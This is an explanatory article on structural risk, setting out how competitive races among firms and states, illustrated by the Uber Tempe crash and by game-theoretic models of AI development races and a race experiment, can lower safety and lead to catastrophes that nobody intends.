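# How competition and uncoordinated decisions could cause a catastrophe that no one intends

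## Harm that no one intends: background and terms

Structural risk is danger that comes from people's incentives and surroundings, so changing one person's behaviour barely alters it. Firms, governments or groups each make choices that seem sensible to them, but together those choices cause a harm that none of them wanted. Climate change is the usual example. Drivers, power companies and ministers burn fuel for ordinary reasons, and the engines work as designed. Social scientists have long studied such outcomes in wars, segregated cities and markets. Writers on artificial intelligence took up the idea in 2019, and much of the current vocabulary comes from them.

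In an invented example, five companies make drip bags for a country's hospitals, and each keeps thirty days of finished stock. One company cuts to twenty, saves on warehousing and lowers its price. Hospitals switch to it, so the other four cut as well, and after a few rounds everyone holds four days. A production manager at one of the companies objects and resigns, but her successor makes the cut. To save a little more, all five buy their valves from the same cheap factory. Then a fire closes the factory for three weeks. Thirty days of stock would have covered the gap, but the companies have only four, and because they all run out at the same time, none can cover for another. Hospitals cancel operations, and the untreated patients come back sicker to emergency wards that are also short of drip bags.

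The price war is a race, a contest in which competitors gain by going further than their rivals and lose ground by being cautious. It continues after the manager leaves because whoever takes her job faces the same prices, and it leaves the industry with almost no spare capacity. The shared valve factory then causes a common-cause failure, in which parts that seemed independent fail at once. The trouble in the wards is a cascade, in which each failure causes or worsens the next.

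### The last step in a causal chain

By 2019 most people who wrote about the dangers of AI sorted them into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that somebody used a system unethically, most clearly out of malice, as with a forged video meant to disrupt an election. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way its makers had not intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels focus attention on the last step of a causal chain, either the person who abused the technology or the machine that went wrong. People then mostly propose remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for culprits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that asking why a slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off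 the avalanche. Their historical example is the European railways, which worked exactly as designed but, on one contested reading, helped bring on the First World War.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how a technology changes the structure in ways that push even competent and well-meaning people towards risky choices, and how the existing structure shapes people's decisions about the technology.

Nuclear deterrence shows how technology can affect structure. It rests on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. If AI made submarines and mobile launchers easy to track, that confidence would shrink, and a government with purely defensive aims might escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war could be fought without any AI weapons. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) keeps both directions of influence and adds a category for harmful feedback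 loops.

### The Uber crash and the replacement test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate how structure affects decisions with a crash that looked like a plain accident. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car had detected her early enough to stop and that engineers had deliberately switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Matousek and Bort's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* gives a similar account, drawing on employees and internal documents, in which part of the motive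 was to impress the chief executive on a planned demonstration ride.

The official investigation complicates this account because it partly supports the early critics of the vision system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote. The sensors did detect Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, discarded the record of her movement each time it reclassified her, and registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

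Two separate braking systems failed to help her, for different reasons:

- **The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brakes.** Uber disabled them whenever its own software drove. Both companies gave technical grounds: the two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not rank commands from two sources. In Volvo's simulations these brakes avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path, and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.
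- **Uber's own braking.** The software held back hard braking for one second after it registered an emergency, because the company worried about false alarms and the violent manoeuvres they would cause.

A competitive motive explains the one-second delay fairly well, but it explains the decision to turn off Volvo's automatic braking less well. The technical obstacle to keeping that braking on can't have been insuperable, though, because Uber left it on when it resumed testing in December 2018. In autumn 2017 the company had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test vehicles, and according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the change doubled the miles that a pair of drivers could log. The NTSB blamed an inadequate safety culture and did not mention competition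 in its findings. The evidence that competitive pressure played a part is fair, but it comes from press interviews and some internal documents, which are a poor guide to how large that part was.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument suggests testing whether a risk is structural by asking how much it would fall if one participant were replaced with a more careful one. A structural risk would hardly change, whereas a large drop would mean the problem lay largely with that participant.

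The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so a different operator might well have saved Herzberg. But replacing her would probably have done little to reduce the risk from the test programme. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe alone. Although its managers checked the in-car video only occasionally, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The operator in the crash had already driven the same loop 73 times under software control, and the attention of anyone else working alone in that seat night after night would probably drift too.

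The answer changes if we imagine a different company in Uber's place. A more careful company could have kept the second operator and found a way to keep the Volvo brakes, as Uber did after the crash, and its cars would have been much safer. The danger was structural from the driver's position but much less so from that of the company's leaders. The test gives a clear answer only when it specifies the participant and the risk.

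*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, gives a definition close to this test. It defines structural harms as those that arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. Read strictly, this definition applies to a single event and would exclude the Tempe crash. Applied to the level of risk, it would cover more cases, because a danger can remain after every individual who might trigger it is gone. The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic processes" for processes that tend to run their course whoever carries out the steps.

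### When each choice is reasonable

The table shows how sensible choices can leave everyone worse off. Two of the drip-bag firms each earn 10 if both keep their full stock. If only one firm cuts its stock, it takes 3 of its rival's profit. Each cut also makes a national shortage more likely, which lowers each firm's expected profit by 2. The first number in each cell is firm A's profit and the second is firm B's.

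| | B keeps its stock | B cuts its stock |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its stock** | 10, 10 | 5, 11 |
| **A cuts its stock** | 11, 5 | 6, 6 |

If B keeps its stock, A earns more by cutting (11 rather than 10). If B cuts, A still earns more by cutting (6 rather than 5). The same is true for B, so both cut and earn 6 each, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping their stock. Neither firm has miscalculated, and better information would not help them, because each prefers to cut even when it knows every payoff in the table.

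A's cut leaves B worse off by 5, and A bears none of that loss. A loss or gain that falls on people other than the one who decides is called an externality. A gains 3 of that 5, but the other 2 is extra danger that benefits nobody, and patients face further danger that the table doesn't include. The low chance of a shortage is also a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it, and one hospital's safety doesn't reduce another's. Firms that can't charge for a public good tend to supply too little of it.

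With only two firms, replacing one with a careful firm would halve the added danger, from 4 to 2. If twenty firms contributed equally to the same 4, reforming one would reduce it by 0.2, and that firm would lose customers. An enforceable rule against cutting would bring everyone back to 10. A legislature or regulator can impose such a rule within a country, but as Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out, no legitimate authority exists above countries.

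### Labels and blame

Not everyone likes the three-way division. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objects mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only choices. He argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. He thinks "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and most people are merely selfish enough to accept some risk for a large personal gain. He also rejects "accident", because it excuses developers who should have known better. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied under the post that, for a deployed product, "accident" sounds to him more like an assignment of blame. He noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular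 person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only take more care, when incentives will keep pushing them to take less.

This disagreement is partly about a word's connotations. The harder objection is that if nearly every risk has structural causes, the label doesn't distinguish between risks. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, answers this objection by treating structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. Asking what share of AI risk is structural then makes no sense, but one can still ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk and how much changing them would help. On this view, the Uber crash involved some incompetence as well as bad incentives. Official and industry classifications now allow for such overlap.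 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks and states that one risk may belong to several categories, and Shah and colleagues say the same about their own categories.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort by accountability instead. Their decision tree for society-wide harms from AI first asks whether one unified group is primarily accountable for the technology. If so, the later questions concern what its creators expected and intended, and whether they acted for a state. The answers yield five classes:

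- technology with a bigger effect than its creators expected
- technology with a worse effect than they expected
- wilful indifference to harm
- criminal weaponisation
- state weaponisation

If no single group is accountable, the harm belongs to a sixth class, "diffusion of responsibility". Critch and Russell compare it to a tragedy of the commons, where many users ruin a shared resource that none of them owns. Their example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. This class is narrower than structural risk. It excludes a firm that knowingly sells a dangerous product because its rivals do, since that firm would count as wilfully indifferent, however strong the pressure on it.

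People can be to blame for harm they did not intend. A commenter under the *Clarifications* post uses a scale from law that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident, and conduct in a race often falls somewhere in the middle. NTSB vice-chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that the Tempe crash, in which a self-driving Uber killed a woman, "was not an accident", because it was predictable and avoidable. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called it "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (Insurance Journal, 2019). A prosecutor found Uber not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*), but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

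*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on AI risk, who put competitive dynamics among the most severe AI risks. For most of the risks in the study, they assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The death in Tempe and the stock-market plunge that lasted minutes were far too small to count as catastrophes. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a usable threshold. In this essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether some future technology could devastate civilisation by default. He counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion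 people. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's population. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and output regained most of that loss within a few years.

Bostrom deliberately set this threshold below extinction. He wanted to know what could justify drastic measures such as much heavier surveillance or a world government, and people might reasonably accept those to prevent something well short of extinction. The difference also matters for competition and cascades, because a breakdown of trade, power and food supply might kill a billion people and still leave survivors in many places who could farm and rebuild. Anyone arguing that such a breakdown would lead to extinction would have to explain what kills the survivors.

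## How a race lowers safety: the formal models

In the drip-bag example, each firm could only keep its stock or cut it, and no firm started ahead. In mathematical models of races, competitors can give up safety by degrees, and some are stronger than others. In the newer models, they also watch one another and respond. Most people who build these models write about AI, but much of the reasoning applies to other contests in which the winner gains a lot and haste endangers everyone.

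### A single choice of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that later work on AI races often starts from. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

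A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Commercial stakes are enough to create enmity, even without hatred. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that enmity can be low simply because coming first brings no great advantage.

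Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI works. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

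The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing the lead, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap Δ is at least as large as the enmity *e*.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.4 and the gap is unchanged, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. The leader would still prefer to take full precautions, but the follower could then win with a safety of just under 0.8. Winning that way would be worth just under 0.8 to the follower, more than the 0.6 it would get from the leader's certain success. When the leader's safety is 0.5, the follower gains nothing by overtaking, since overtaking and staying behind are both worth 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach such a point gradually, as each reduces its precautions a little in response to the other.

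A large lead lets the leader take more precautions. At enmity 0.4, a leader who is 0.4 ahead can take every precaution and still win. The gap has a similar effect in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. The state in front may pause because its position is strong, while the state behind is tempted to take fewer precautions.

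The percentages assume that one unit of safety reduces speed by exactly as much as one unit of capability increases it. Nobody has measured this trade-off for any real technology, so the percentages are not forecasts. The more useful result is whether each factor raises or lowers the risk.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over many possible races, in which each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, ability mostly decides who wins and skipping precautions gains little. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

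| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the leader and the runner-up. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it gives less weight to the danger that its own AI would create.

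More surprisingly, public knowledge of the teams' capabilities lowers safety overall in this model. When a team knows nothing about capabilities, a small cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning, but the same cut can win the race for a team that knows it is just behind. A leader that knows it is far ahead has less reason to cut safety, but the added risk in close races outweighs this benefit.

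There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams and both enmity and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if teams know everyone's capability and 78 per cent if they know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and the most capable team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

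Since lower enmity always helps, Bova and colleagues looked for a way to lower it by contract. Under a "windfall clause", firms promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Losing then hurts less, because some of the winner's prize goes to things the losers value. In the race with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, if the firms value the donations at 60 per cent of a win of their own, pledging half the prize lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 68 per cent. If they pledge nine-tenths, the leader can choose full safety. The weak point is enforcement, since a firm that had just won such a prize might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

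### When rivals can respond

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and cannot react to each other. Real developers can change pace at any time, and a firm might slow down because it expects its rival to do the same. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) asked when profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them to.

In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face the same hazard rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until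 then, a firm's profit grows at rate α per unit of its own progress and shrinks at rate β per unit of its rival's, with α larger than β.

The simplest case has a constant hazard λ above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β a year. They discount future profits at rate *r*, and the hazard acts as a further discount, because later profits arrive only if no disaster has come first. If both firms pace, moving along the threshold at speed *g*, profits grow more slowly but face no hazard. Per unit of current profit, the two futures are worth:

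- both race: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)
- both pace: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down.

In an invented example, a year of racing adds 30 per cent to a firm's own profit and takes 20 per cent off its rival's, the discount rate is 15 per cent a year, and the safety threshold rises at half of racing speed. Once the hazard reaches 5 per cent a year, each firm is worth more if both pace than if both race. At a hazard of 10 per cent, a firm is worth 10 times its current annual profit if both pace and 6.7 times if both race.

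Even so, two firms facing a 10 per cent hazard can stay stuck in a race. If both slow down, each loses 15 percentage points of growth from its own progress but gets 10 back because its rival has slowed too. The net loss of 5 points is well below the hazard avoided. A firm that slows alone loses the full 15 points to avoid a hazard of 10, and it avoids that hazard only while it holds the lead, because otherwise its rival takes the technology past the threshold anyway. Racing is therefore the best response to a rival that always races.

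| Hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Under 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 5% to 15% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Over 15% a year | Only pacing |

In the middle row, the outcome depends on what the racers expect of each other. The gain from racing against a determined racer may also be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked cases, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns only 1.5 per cent less than one that races throughout. Even a loss this small is enough to keep the race going, though a fairly modest payment or penalty might end it.

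The top row shows a different problem, a conflict between the firms and everyone else. When the hazard is below 5 per cent, both firms prefer the race, so talks between them would achieve nothing. But a hazard of 4 per cent a year adds up to a one-in-three chance of disaster within a decade.

Faster safety research raises the level of capability that is safe. It also lets firms that keep to this threshold move faster, so they lose less by holding back. In the example, if the threshold rose at 80 per cent of racing speed, the two limits would fall to 2 and 6 per cent, and a 10 per cent hazard would lie in the region where only pacing lasts.

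The results in the table assume that firms start near the threshold. If the technology is already far above it, waiting for safety research to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued danger, and even firms willing to pace would keep racing. On this model, a hazard that would have led firms to hold back early on may not do so later.

### When the size of the disaster drops out

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back when the danger is great enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes nearly the opposite, that a disaster shared by all players does not deter them, no matter how large it is.

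In Tan's model two players decide when to deploy a very powerful AI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system works and, in the simplest version, whoever deployed first takes the whole prize *V*. Otherwise disaster strikes, and it costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are:

- the player who deploys first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- the player who comes second: −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*.

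Suppose the chance of success is one half, the prize is 100, the disaster costs each player 100, and deployment costs 10. Going first is worth −10 and coming second −50, so a player deploys despite expecting a loss. If the disaster costs 1,000, the payoffs fall to −460 and −500, and going first is still better by 40. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It widens as the disaster gets worse, because the prize needed to justify the risk rises while the prize at which players deploy stays the same.

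Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A government that holds back from a first strike keeps the peace, so it would suffer a nuclear war only if it attacked. In the AI race, holding back doesn't protect a player, because its rival deploys instead.

The result depends on that last assumption. Tan compares only going first and coming second, so somebody always deploys, and the chance of failure is the same whoever it is. Both players would be better off if neither deployed, since 0 is better than −10, but the comparison omits that option. Tan argues that the race is already under way, so each player has to treat its opponent's acceleration as given. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in a 2025 model of the choice before a race begins, found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

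Without this assumption, the size of the disaster matters again, because holding back can make the disaster less likely. Suppose it lowers the chance from 50 to 40 per cent, perhaps because the rival uses the extra time for testing. With a disaster cost of 100, going first is still better, at −10 against −40. With a cost of 1,000, going first is worth −460 and holding back is worth −400, so the player holds back.

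This also explains why the other models behave differently, even though a disaster in those models also harms everyone. In Armstrong's model, a developer that is behind may choose not to overtake the leader because it could win only by building something more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down delays the danger while safety research advances, and its rival may slow down in return. Tan's result holds for a race in which restraint changes only who wins. Whether AI development is such a race probably depends on how close the rivals are and how much testing a delay allows.

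The risk of disaster can even make developers move faster. If a developer believes that its own system has a 60 per cent chance of working and its rival's only 50 per cent, deploying first seems to make everyone safer, and the apparent benefit grows with the size of the disaster. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Two developers can each believe that their own system is more likely to work, although at least one must be wrong.

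Tan proposes two remedies, both of which change the developers' payoffs. In one, a developer posts a bond in advance and forfeits it if it deploys without independent safety certification. The bond would have to be twice *D* to remove the suicide region completely. Tan concedes that this is impossible when *D* is the cost of global ruin, though a smaller bond would still help. The other remedy is to share the prize, as in a windfall clause. In the original example, promising the second player about 45 per cent of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy too early.

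### Whether rivals should know more about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information usually raises the danger, but Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder. In an extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new technology stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment. A firm can then abandon joint pacing and race unseen, building a lasting lead before its rival notices.

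Under their formula, with the invented figures used above, joint pacing can survive a delay of nearly six years when the hazard is 10 per cent a year. At 6 per cent, it breaks down if the delay exceeds about one year. Openness therefore matters most where restraint is only slightly better than racing. Below 5 per cent, no amount of openness would sustain pacing, and above 15 per cent, pacing can survive any delay.

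The two findings are compatible because they concern different information used at different times. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make one final choice. No team can respond afterwards if a rival cuts safety, so learning that a rival is close only encourages a team to cut its own. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing while the race continues, so each knows that the others will respond if it speeds up. A ranking published just before an irreversible decision could therefore make matters worse, while continuous monitoring of development could support an agreement. Tan expects verification to have both effects in turn. Early on, it would reduce the pressure to rush, because everyone could see that no rival was close to deployment. Near the end, a developer that saw the leader about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

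In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the two economists studied firms that cannot resume development once they stop. Here the danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the danger outweighs what a firm would gain by continuing after its rival has stopped. At that point, a firm whose rival had stopped would stop too, so either firm can stop knowing that the other will follow.

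This reasoning is weaker when news travels slowly. A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If news travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. In the paper's numerical example, though, this requires an average delay about 15 times as long as the average wait for a disaster. The firms in that example are patient and value a safe future more than eight times as much as a future of racing, so even a slim chance that the rival will notice in time makes stopping worthwhile. Less patient firms would need faster news to stop.

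Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be the type that never stops racing, whatever it sees. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact reasonable. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no firm can gain by changing only its own.) At medium trust, the firms may either stop together immediately or never stop. At high trust, two reasonable firms are unlikely to race forever.

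Better monitoring can backfire between these extremes, because a firm loses less by continuing to race until it sees its rival stop. In the numerical example, firms that see only an 8 per cent chance that their rival is reasonable can still stop together when news is slow. When news is somewhat faster, they can't, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when news is about four times faster again. A moderately good monitoring system could therefore be worse than a poor one, although the example shows this only for firms with very little trust in each other.

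The same paper ends with a variation in which danger remains after everyone has stopped. A firm then weighs its gain from further progress against only the danger that progress would add, and the existing danger makes it value the future less. Suppose the next step raises profits by 20 per cent and adds 3 percentage points to the annual hazard, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. A firm facing a 5 per cent background hazard stops, but one facing 25 per cent continues because it has less to lose. More danger therefore prolongs the race, whereas it shortens the race in the basic version. Danger also continues during a pause in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but safety research eventually removes it, so firms have a reason to wait.

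### Separating the prize from the shared danger

A drip-bag firm that cut its stock took profit from its rival and added to a shared danger. The economist Li Gan tries to measure the same two effects among AI developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The first is the contest for commercial leadership, in which a lab gains by taking the prize from others. The second is the hazard externality, which arises because each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates.

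Gan models three equal labs during a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model starts with an 18-month takeoff and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Both figures are judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

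| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same research share for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

On these figures, removing the contest achieves 91 per cent of what a common rule would. But that share depends on which effect Gan removes first. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 per cent with the contest still running, and the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the original gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to every other reason for speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65 per cent. When Gan starts from a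 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the average falls to 44 per cent, and the externality (the danger that labs don't count) accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

These estimates are weaker evidence about real labs than their precision suggests. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and set the strength of the contest to produce that result, without observing how strongly the prize drives developers. The estimated strength of the contest would therefore include the effect of anything else that makes labs hurry, such as optimism about safety or national rivalry. Gan acknowledges that the calibration largely determines the contest's share of the incentive to race.

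The comparisons between policies are more informative, though they rest on the same assumptions. If only one of the three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two slow down only partly. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three. If every lab raises the safety share of its computing power from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs also race harder, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but no speed limit, to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race.

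In theory, complete openness would improve safety as much as a common rule would. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the whole industry and increase the danger. Each lab would then have the same reasons for caution as the industry as a whole. In practice, labs publish late and leave much out, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors, which are not in the model.

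### What the models leave out

The models in Fudenberg and Koh's two papers and Tan's paper have only two players, so each player's restraint matters a great deal to the other. In a larger field, one firm's decision to slow down may hardly affect how fast the technology advances. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for a definite stopping point extends to any number of firms if everyone sees every stop immediately. But each firm must then trust all the others. A firm that is 90 per cent sure of each of 19 independent rivals can be only 14 per cent sure of them all.

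Models with more players simplify in other ways. In Gan's model, the labs are identical and their research share never changes. *To regulate or not* (2019) allows any number of teams, which choose safe or unsafe development in each round and divide the market according to their speed. Customers may discover unsafe work and abandon it. None of these models includes many varied rivals that watch one another and adapt.

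Most of the models also assume that everybody knows how dangerous the technology is. In the invented example for *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, suppose the true hazard is 10 per cent a year but both firms believe it is 4 per cent. Each firm then expects racing to be worth 11.1 times its current profit and pacing to be worth 10 times, so both race. Racing is actually worth only 6.7 times current profit. Monitoring each other better would not help, because the firms are wrong about the technology. Disagreement about the danger could be just as harmful, since the most optimistic developer may set the pace for the rest. People also don't always calculate as the models require. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race in which fear of falling behind was one reason participants chose the unsafe option.

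The largest omission from these models is the effect on people outside the race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, so an event that bankrupted two companies would count the same in their decisions as one that also killed a billion people. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find restraint easier if they cared about the wider losses. Gan's common rule has the same gap. It maximises the labs' joint payoff, which excludes both what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what it would gain from having useful AI sooner. Even rivals that cooperated perfectly may therefore choose a pace far from the one everyone else would choose for them.

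## What experiments and the AI industry show about racing

The formal models are used to calculate what competitors would do if they reasoned correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an online experiment that tested what people do. Each participant played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development, and neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. A Safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half. An Unsafe choice also earned 1.4 units more than a Safe one in that round, whatever the rival did.

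A race had at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and players who tied took 50 each. But a player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The researchers set a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent for the race, and the player's chance of a setback was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

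The table gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, the average length, when the maximum is 90 per cent.

| Player's own choices | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| All Safe | 59 | 5 |
| One Unsafe, eight Safe | 99 | 7 |
| Eight Unsafe, one Safe | 24 | 17 |
| All Unsafe | 12 | 7 |

A player can beat a rival that always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe just once, which brings only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, a player does best by losing narrowly, because losers never face a setback.

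### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. They also expected people who accepted more risk in a separate gambling task to take more chances in the race, but choices in the gambling task did not predict choices in the race. The researchers added the 10 per cent condition later.

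They then explored 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to repeat their rivals' previous choices. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round was 0.607, which makes the odds of choosing Unsafe about 1.8 times as high as after a Safe choice. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe choice would do so about 65 per cent of the time after an Unsafe one.

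The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of a player's lead. That result is barely statistically significant, and is not significant if the analysis excludes players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. The payoffs, rather than fear, could also explain the behaviour, because a player who is hopelessly behind in this game risks no setback and still earns 1.4 units more per round by choosing Unsafe.

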